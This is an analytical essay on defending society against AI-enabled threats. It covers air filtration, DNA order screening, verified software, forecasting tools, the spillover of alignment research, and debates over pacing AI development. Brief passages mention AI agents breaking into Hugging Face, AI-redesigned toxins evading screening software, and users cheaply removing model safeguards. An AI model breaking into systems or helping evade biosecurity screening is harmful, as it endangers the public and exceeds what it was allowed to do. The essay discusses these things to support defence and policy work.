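Filters and ventilation remove germs floating in a room, and ultraviolet lamps can disable them. A filter doesn't have to recognise a germ to catch it, so it works on ordinary flu, a virus that escaped from a laboratory or one that somebody designed with AI. In the standard Wells–Riley model, a person in a shared room has this chance of becoming infected:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*k*/*Q*)

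*Q* is the supply of clean air, and *k* depends on how many people are infectious, how much virus they breathe out and how long everyone stays. If the chance of infection is 20 per cent, doubling the clean air cuts it to about 11 per cent, and six times as much cuts it to about 4 per cent.

Partial protection can be enough to stop an epidemic, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each person would otherwise infect three others, and cleaner air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then wear masks or stay at home when infectious, and this prevents 60 per cent of the infections they would have caused, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months in much this way.

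Protective equipment such as respirators already exists, and it also reduces colds and flu, so its owners get some benefit even if no biological attack comes. Waiting for an emergency to buy it is risky. In March 2020, US health officials said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks that a severe pandemic would require, and factories needed months to catch up. Attackers gain almost nothing from this work, since a group that wants to wear respirators while releasing a virus can already buy them.

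Clean air does nothing against germs that spread through food, water or insects. There is also less evidence from real buildings than from laboratories. A randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found somewhat fewer respiratory infections, but the difference on its main measure could have been due to chance. The lamps were only in shared areas, so the trial may understate the effect of treating a whole building.

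### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy custom DNA from companies. These companies can screen each order by comparing it with the sequences of dangerous germs and toxins and checking who the customer is. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, point out that screening helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Someone with an AI's instructions for making a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

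Screening software recognises dangers by their resemblance to known ones, so how well it works depends slightly on how the threat arose. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed many of them. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Funders should therefore expect to pay for repeated updates.

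Incomplete coverage is probably a bigger weakness. In an experiment that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening 95 per cent of orders may provide much less than 95 per cent of the protection of screening them all. Some laboratories also make DNA on their own machines, and that DNA goes unscreened unless the manufacturer has built screening into the machine.

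Attackers could learn which DNA sequences are dangerous from a public list of sequences to block. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, encrypts both the list and the customer's DNA order, so its computers can find a match without revealing either.

### Software with a proof

Programmers usually test software by trying it on many inputs. In formal verification, they write down exactly what the program must do and prove that it does this on every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. If the proof rules out a flaw, no human or AI can find it, however good at hacking they become.

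In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, while the proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. DARPA later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of a less important part of its computer system. The hackers couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

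A proof covers only the specified properties, and it assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2018, researchers showed that many common processors could leak secrets even when the software was correct. The labor required is a more serious obstacle. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, verifying a program of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a separate program checks the proof.

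Funding a verified program gives attackers very little help. But training a model to prove things about software probably also makes it better at finding flaws, and a failed proof can point directly to one. Funders can reduce this spillover by using existing models and spending on specifications, proof-checkers and replacing old programs.

### AI tools for forecasting and judgement

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues for speeding up AI applications that help society handle the dangers of AI. Forethought favours three kinds: tools that help people understand a situation, such as forecasting and fact-checking; tools that help them cooperate, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification; and tools for particular dangers, such as systems that watch for new pathogens.

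According to Forethought, progress in AI makes many applications possible, but someone still has to build each one. Companies quickly build those that customers will pay for, so a charity might bring them forward by only weeks or months, but it might bring neglected ones forward by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, a short gain could let a protective application arrive before the danger it addresses. A charity can also start this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application more often requires wide agreement.

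Forethought suggests that funders could collect specialised data, create tests for developers to aim at, or build software around existing models. They could also make an application easier to use and persuade AI companies to give it computing power. Forethought wanted about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk to make this work their focus in 2025. Its *Design sketches* (2026) gives examples, including a tool that would be as easy to use as a search engine and answer questions about the future as accurately as a superforecaster.

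Tools that improve judgement could help with any threat, including one nobody has imagined, so they have the widest use of the five safeguards. But a forecast protects people only if somebody acts on it. The smallpox experts who advised the mousepox scientists, for example, understood the implications and still saw no reason to suppress the results.

Attackers could also benefit, since an army could use good forecasts to plan an invasion. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group take power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people who use threats. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* explores safer designs, such as AI intermediaries that let people use sensitive information in a negotiation without disclosing it more widely.

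Another problem with funding a forecasting test is that developers can train on it, and the gains might transfer to many other abilities because forecasting depends on general reasoning. A better interface for an existing model carries less of this risk. It also speeds up adoption, which often matters more than another improvement in accuracy.

### Alignment research and learning from human feedback

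An AI that is reliably motivated to behave safely won't turn a new ability against people on its own, whatever the ability is. Alignment does much less to stop a person who wants to cause harm and can choose a different model. Alignment researchers can start work on today's models, but they don't know how many of their results will hold for more capable ones. Their research may also make AI more capable.

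Learning from human feedback is the main historical case. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. A second model learned to give each clip a score, *r*, that predicted the answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer A. The robot then learned to earn high scores through reinforcement learning. It managed a backflip after people had compared about 900 pairs of clips, which took them less than an hour. The method was attractive for safety because people could teach a goal that they recognised but couldn't write down.

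In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November. By one estimate it had 100 million users within about two months, and other companies hurried to release competing products. Safety research had helped create a very popular product and probably drew more money into AI.

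Christiano defended the work on human feedback in 2023. He considered human feedback the simplest approach to alignment that might work, and thought researchers needed it in place before they could study harder problems, such as supervising an AI whose output people can't judge. He believed the work had little effect on AI progress, because companies could have got much of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and somebody would soon have developed the method anyway. He also argued that leaving abilities unused makes people underestimate AI for longer and makes progress more abrupt when developers catch up.

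Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a stricter rule in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), that safety researchers should avoid advancing general capabilities and judge their work by whether it improves safety relative to capability. Their list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, which are much of what human feedback improves.

If Christiano is right that someone else would have developed the method, the research did little harm, but safety funders also gained little by paying for something that companies wanted. His point about harder problems is more persuasive, because a lot of later alignment research did build on human feedback. Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule is easier to apply before anyone knows how a project will turn out, but following it strictly would exclude a project with a large safety benefit and a tiny spillover. A limit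 on the spillover ratio would suit funders better, if they can estimate that ratio.

### Measuring a safety project's spillover

A developer can measure part of the spillover by comparing two copies of a model that differ only in whether they use the safety method. Evaluators give both copies a wide range of capability tests, including separate tests of hacking and weapon-related biology, since an average could hide a jump in either.

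An index of general capability can convert a method's capability gain into months of progress. On one of Epoch AI's scales, the best models gained about 0.6 points a year, so a method that adds 0.05 points equals about one month of progress. If the same method also brings a working safeguard forward by six months, its spillover ratio is one month to six, or about one sixth. This assumes that advancing general capability by a month also brings the dangerous use forward by a month.

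The six months of safety progress is much harder to estimate than the one month, because researchers have no comparable index for safety. The experiment also misses effects outside the model. For example, training with human feedback probably sped up AI largely by making ChatGPT popular, and comparing two copies of the model would not have revealed that. Researchers could look for some of these effects by tracking which later products and papers use a safety method, much as economists trace a grant's influence through patents.

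### What funders now pay for

In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) values the support at up to £300 million. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that only £100 million of this is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to models, which can help scientists design countermeasures but can't be spent on masks or ventilation. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the laboratory is part of a £600 million package that also covers cyber defences and research.

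The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised far more. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But a commitment of that size that the foundation announced in October 2025 covered both curing diseases and AI resilience, so much of the money may go to medical research.

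Other programmes are much smaller. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for work on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment research fund in 2025. The Hewlett Foundation is paying $3.4 million to find out whether AI models' scores on biology tests reflect what the models can do in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). That project could show funders how urgently they need safeguards, though it doesn't build any itself. 80,000 Hours reports that Buterin's essay also inspired the company Entrepreneur First to start a programme for founders of defensive start-ups.

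Most of these programmes are too new to judge. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, has clearer results. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws the organisers hadn't known about. Each task cost about $152 on average. But the teams agreed to publish their systems, and an attacker can use the part that finds flaws and ignore the part that repairs them. The contest does worse on the third test than a verified program would, but it was probably still worthwhile, because attackers had other ways to find flaws and the repairs helped defenders.

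### Can defence keep up?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, is pessimistic about defensive acceleration. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that defences would have to work in every relevant field, which they call "a very strong requirement". If defenders had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping up in each of five fields, their chance of keeping up in all five would be 59 per cent. Defenders also cannot rely on threats of retaliation, because some terrorists are willing to die.

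Barnett and Scher accept that better defences may avoid some risks, and they want researchers to identify and build the most important defences. They object to relying on defence instead of controlling AI, so a funder who agrees with them can still pay for air filters.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues more narrowly that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A virus can spread much faster than scientists can develop a cure, and many viruses still have none. People attacking infrastructure need only one overlooked flaw, and the damage can last. For example, hackers who made enough smart thermostats switch on and off together might burn out transformers that take years to replace. Hendrycks and his co-authors think defenders do better with software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

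Their argument about biology applies mainly to treatments that scientists develop after an attack begins. Filters and stockpiled respirators would already be in place, although they wouldn't protect crops or wild animals. Infrastructure is harder to defend, and its operators may be making the problem worse. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than people can protect it against the risks.

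Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, than limit who can use powerful AI. They argue that such limits rely on a single barrier, which could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train models, and that freely available models are only months behind the best. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that some developers release models without safeguards, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models.

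As a precedent, Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software enormous numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, yet they became a standard tool of defence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because fuzzers mostly find flaws, whereas Mythos Preview improved sharply at exploiting them. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

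The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes measures such as early-warning systems as "no regret" policies because they help however AI develops. But it acknowledges that another of its proposals, making powerful models widely available, could make a superintelligence harder to control. That proposal also does badly on the third test, since attackers get the models too.

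In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on politics, because a president can restrict a few AI companies by order, whereas resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate for years. None of these critics and supporters opposes building defences, but they disagree about how much else is necessary.

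### Countries that can't install safeguards in time

Defences that work in rich countries may reach poorer ones late or not at all. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that adapting to AI requires suitable institutions as well as money and technical skill. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Access to clean air would also be uneven. Nearly a billion people depend on clinics with unreliable electricity or none, so filters that need constant power would do little for them.

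Some safeguards are easier to share. Copying verified software costs almost nothing, though technicians still have to install it. Reusable respirators need no electricity and last for years. When one country screens DNA orders, it protects people everywhere from dangerous orders placed there, but attackers can look for the country with the weakest rules. A rich country that pays for screening abroad therefore also protects itself.

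A company that releases a model once American hospitals have repaired their software may expose hospitals elsewhere that haven't. Suppose rich countries finish installing a safeguard two months before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, and poorer countries finish three years after the rich ones. The poorer countries would be exposed for 34 months, but a funder who looked only at the rich countries would see no exposure.

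## Would slowing AI as a whole work better than slowing its dangerous uses?

Safeguards that take years to install would protect more people if dangerous abilities arrived later. The halt on AI cryptography research was meant to delay one such ability. If dangerous abilities can't be separated from useful ones, AI companies could instead slow the development of all new abilities while people keep using existing models.

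Supporters of slowing AI as a whole call it pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing, which means choosing how fast progress goes, from a pause, which stops progress altogether. He also warns that nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice.

### What a general slowdown changes

Slowing AI as a whole doesn't require anyone to forecast which ability will come next. If a government slowed AI because it was worried about biological weapons, and AI then unexpectedly became good at code-breaking, the government would have gained time to prepare for both.

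Pacing can also change the order in which a safeguard and a danger arrive, even if it slows useful and harmful research equally, because people can keep installing safeguards at the usual speed. Suppose a safeguard needs 6 months of research and then 12 months of installation, while the danger needs 12 months of research. The danger arrives 6 months before the safeguard is in place. If all research takes twice as long, both arrive in month 24.

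A general slowdown instead lengthens exposure when the safeguard is late because of research. If the safeguard needs 18 months of research and no installation, exposure is also 6 months without a slowdown, but halving the speed of all research doubles it to 12. A general slowdown therefore works better for safeguards that already exist but need installing, such as post-quantum encryption, than for safeguards that depend on more capable AI.

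The main drawback of slowing AI as a whole is that the benefits of new models arrive later too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, but he still argues for slowing down. A rule that slowed only dangerous uses would avoid most of this delay if it worked.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI has its effects. If so, a slowdown would delay fewer benefits than it might seem, because companies and hospitals are still learning to use the models they have. It would also be less necessary, since slow adoption already gives society some time. But attackers often adopt new tools faster than institutions do, so slow adoption delays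 the benefits more reliably than the harms. Extra time helps only if institutions use it, which is a reason to make the institutional reforms that Kapoor and his co-authors want, whether or not AI slows down.

### What AI companies have tried

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

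In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that would guide the speed of the company's work. Its AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announcing that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using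 it in research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The waiting period is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Anthropic can still use its older models for research during the wait and develop new models.

### Why a six-week delay may gain only a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time several kinds of slowdown would gain. The first three rows come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

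| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| A 15 per cent cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability driven by AI research | About a year |

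The six-week delay gains so little because the rest of the research continues. AI progress depends on computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and the work of people and AI systems. Anthropic postponed one training run, but its researchers can keep testing better methods. When they start the run in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang".

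Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. As a rough illustration with a made-up number, suppose the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days later would then set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the project's own estimate is slightly too low.

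A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies repeatedly. Each model helps to build the next, so the delays accumulate. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is still modest because researchers can use the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

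These results broadly agree with Lifland's, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they aren't independent evidence. Lifland describes the estimates for the longer wait as highly uncertain, and they assume that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any of the numbers, because it follows from how much of the research each measure restricts.

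The 2-to-3-day figure also leaves out security work, one of the main reasons for the delay. If engineers need six more weeks to protect the new model, postponing its training by six weeks means thieves can't steal it before the protection is finished. The delay can therefore put one safeguard in place before the danger it addresses, even if dangerous abilities arrive in the world at nearly the same time as they would have without it.

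Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log how they use their computing power, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research before the slowdown, then shifts much of that to serving customers and to safety work.

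A general slowdown doesn't entirely avoid the problem of classification, because an auditor would still have to separate safety research from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would count work that advances both as capabilities research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest getting around this problem by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the computing they do for safety research. A company would then have less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work, because its competitors could read what it published.

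### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Amodei and many other Americans fear that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a Forethought analysis, argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because that lead comes more from computing power than from being a few months ahead in research.

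Parrack puts the US advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. Because several American companies share that power, one leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so research doesn't speed up in proportion. He estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. An equally capable American lab could match its competitor's speed with about 29 per cent of its computing power (1/3.5) and use the rest to serve customers and work on safety and security.

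He adds that a slower pace might not delay progress much overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have prevented some of those delays. This is possible, but one company's setbacks in one year are weak evidence that slowing down would save as much time as it takes.

Parrack's case depends on the United States keeping its advantage in computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if Washington lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, the gap will peak at seven to one in 2027 and fall to between three and five to one by 2030. With strict controls, it would reach twelve to one in 2027 and could be anywhere from five to seventeen to one by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes itself. Parrack and Rhodium may count computing power differently. But if the national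 gap fell from ninefold to threefold and each lab's advantage shrank in proportion, a leading American lab would have only about 1.2 times its competitor's computing power, and its research would be about 8 per cent faster.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals of computing power matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab. By Parrack's figures, a Chinese lab that pooled the computing power of four ordinary competitors would have slightly more than a leading American lab. CSIS expects concentrating enough chips to become harder, because a single leading model may need millions of them by 2030.

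Parrack himself says the lead is worth little if China can steal the models. He argues that this is a reason for pacing, because American companies need time to improve their security. That is persuasive if they spend the time on security, as Anthropic says it is doing. His argument supports a moderate slowdown with strict chip controls much better than it supports slowing down and hoping the lead lasts.

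### How much time a leader can gain

A company or country that slows down alone can delay the first arrival of a new ability by no more than its lead, unless it also slows its rivals. A rival six months behind will reach the same ability six months after the leader would have, even if the leader stops completely. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months.

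Amodei hopes pacing will gain an extra year or two, which American companies probably can't get unless Chinese progress slows too. Some of that slowing might happen automatically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

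Models that anyone can download set another limit. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in computer security at six to seven months. If that gap holds, by about May 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the best closed models of October 2026. Defenders therefore have only a few months to install safeguards after an ability first goes on sale.

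A slowdown at the frontier also doesn't stop existing abilities from getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that takes $1,000 of computing today would take about $77 in a year. Training gets cheaper too. An older projection by the think tank CNAS had the cost of training a model to a given level falling about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. A rule that covers only the most capable models would leave small groups free to catch up with those models cheaply.

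AI is also speeding up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. At twice the old speed, a rival could make up six months of ordinary progress in three. This strengthens the case for restricting how companies use new models in research, but it also means that a company slowing down alone would lose ground faster.

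### Racing ahead in order to be safe

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin opposes a plan that the writer Scott Alexander defends and calls "plan C". Safety-minded companies would race ahead, pause together when their AI is about to become dangerous, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

Racing ahead and then pausing could let researchers study the dangerous system itself, instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with safety research. But it may also leave everyone else less time to prepare. If racing brings the system forward by six months and allows a three-month pause, hospitals and power companies would have three months less.

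Buterin's objection is mainly moral. Every competitor can believe it is the responsible one, and if they all act on that belief, they end up in an ordinary race.

Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract employees and customers, so other companies copy them. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race on both safety and capabilities, which is a bad trade if the best safety practices are still inadequate. The six-week delay counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company gave up part of its lead without waiting for a final, dangerous stage. But Lifland thinks a far longer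 delay is necessary. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, and would rather pause research now and negotiate with China.

### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown would let each company wait without falling behind its competitors, but American antitrust law makes agreeing to one risky. If competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may get worse products than competition would have given them, whatever the companies' motives. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop such cooperation.

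On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

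Anthropic didn't need an agreement with its competitors to delay its own training. A law that set the same limit on the pace of AI development for every American company would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other. But in September, Leicht and Singer reported that President Trump wasn't interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

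An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies either. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Even then, each country would need a way to check that the other was slowing down, and the methods for this are still at an early stage.
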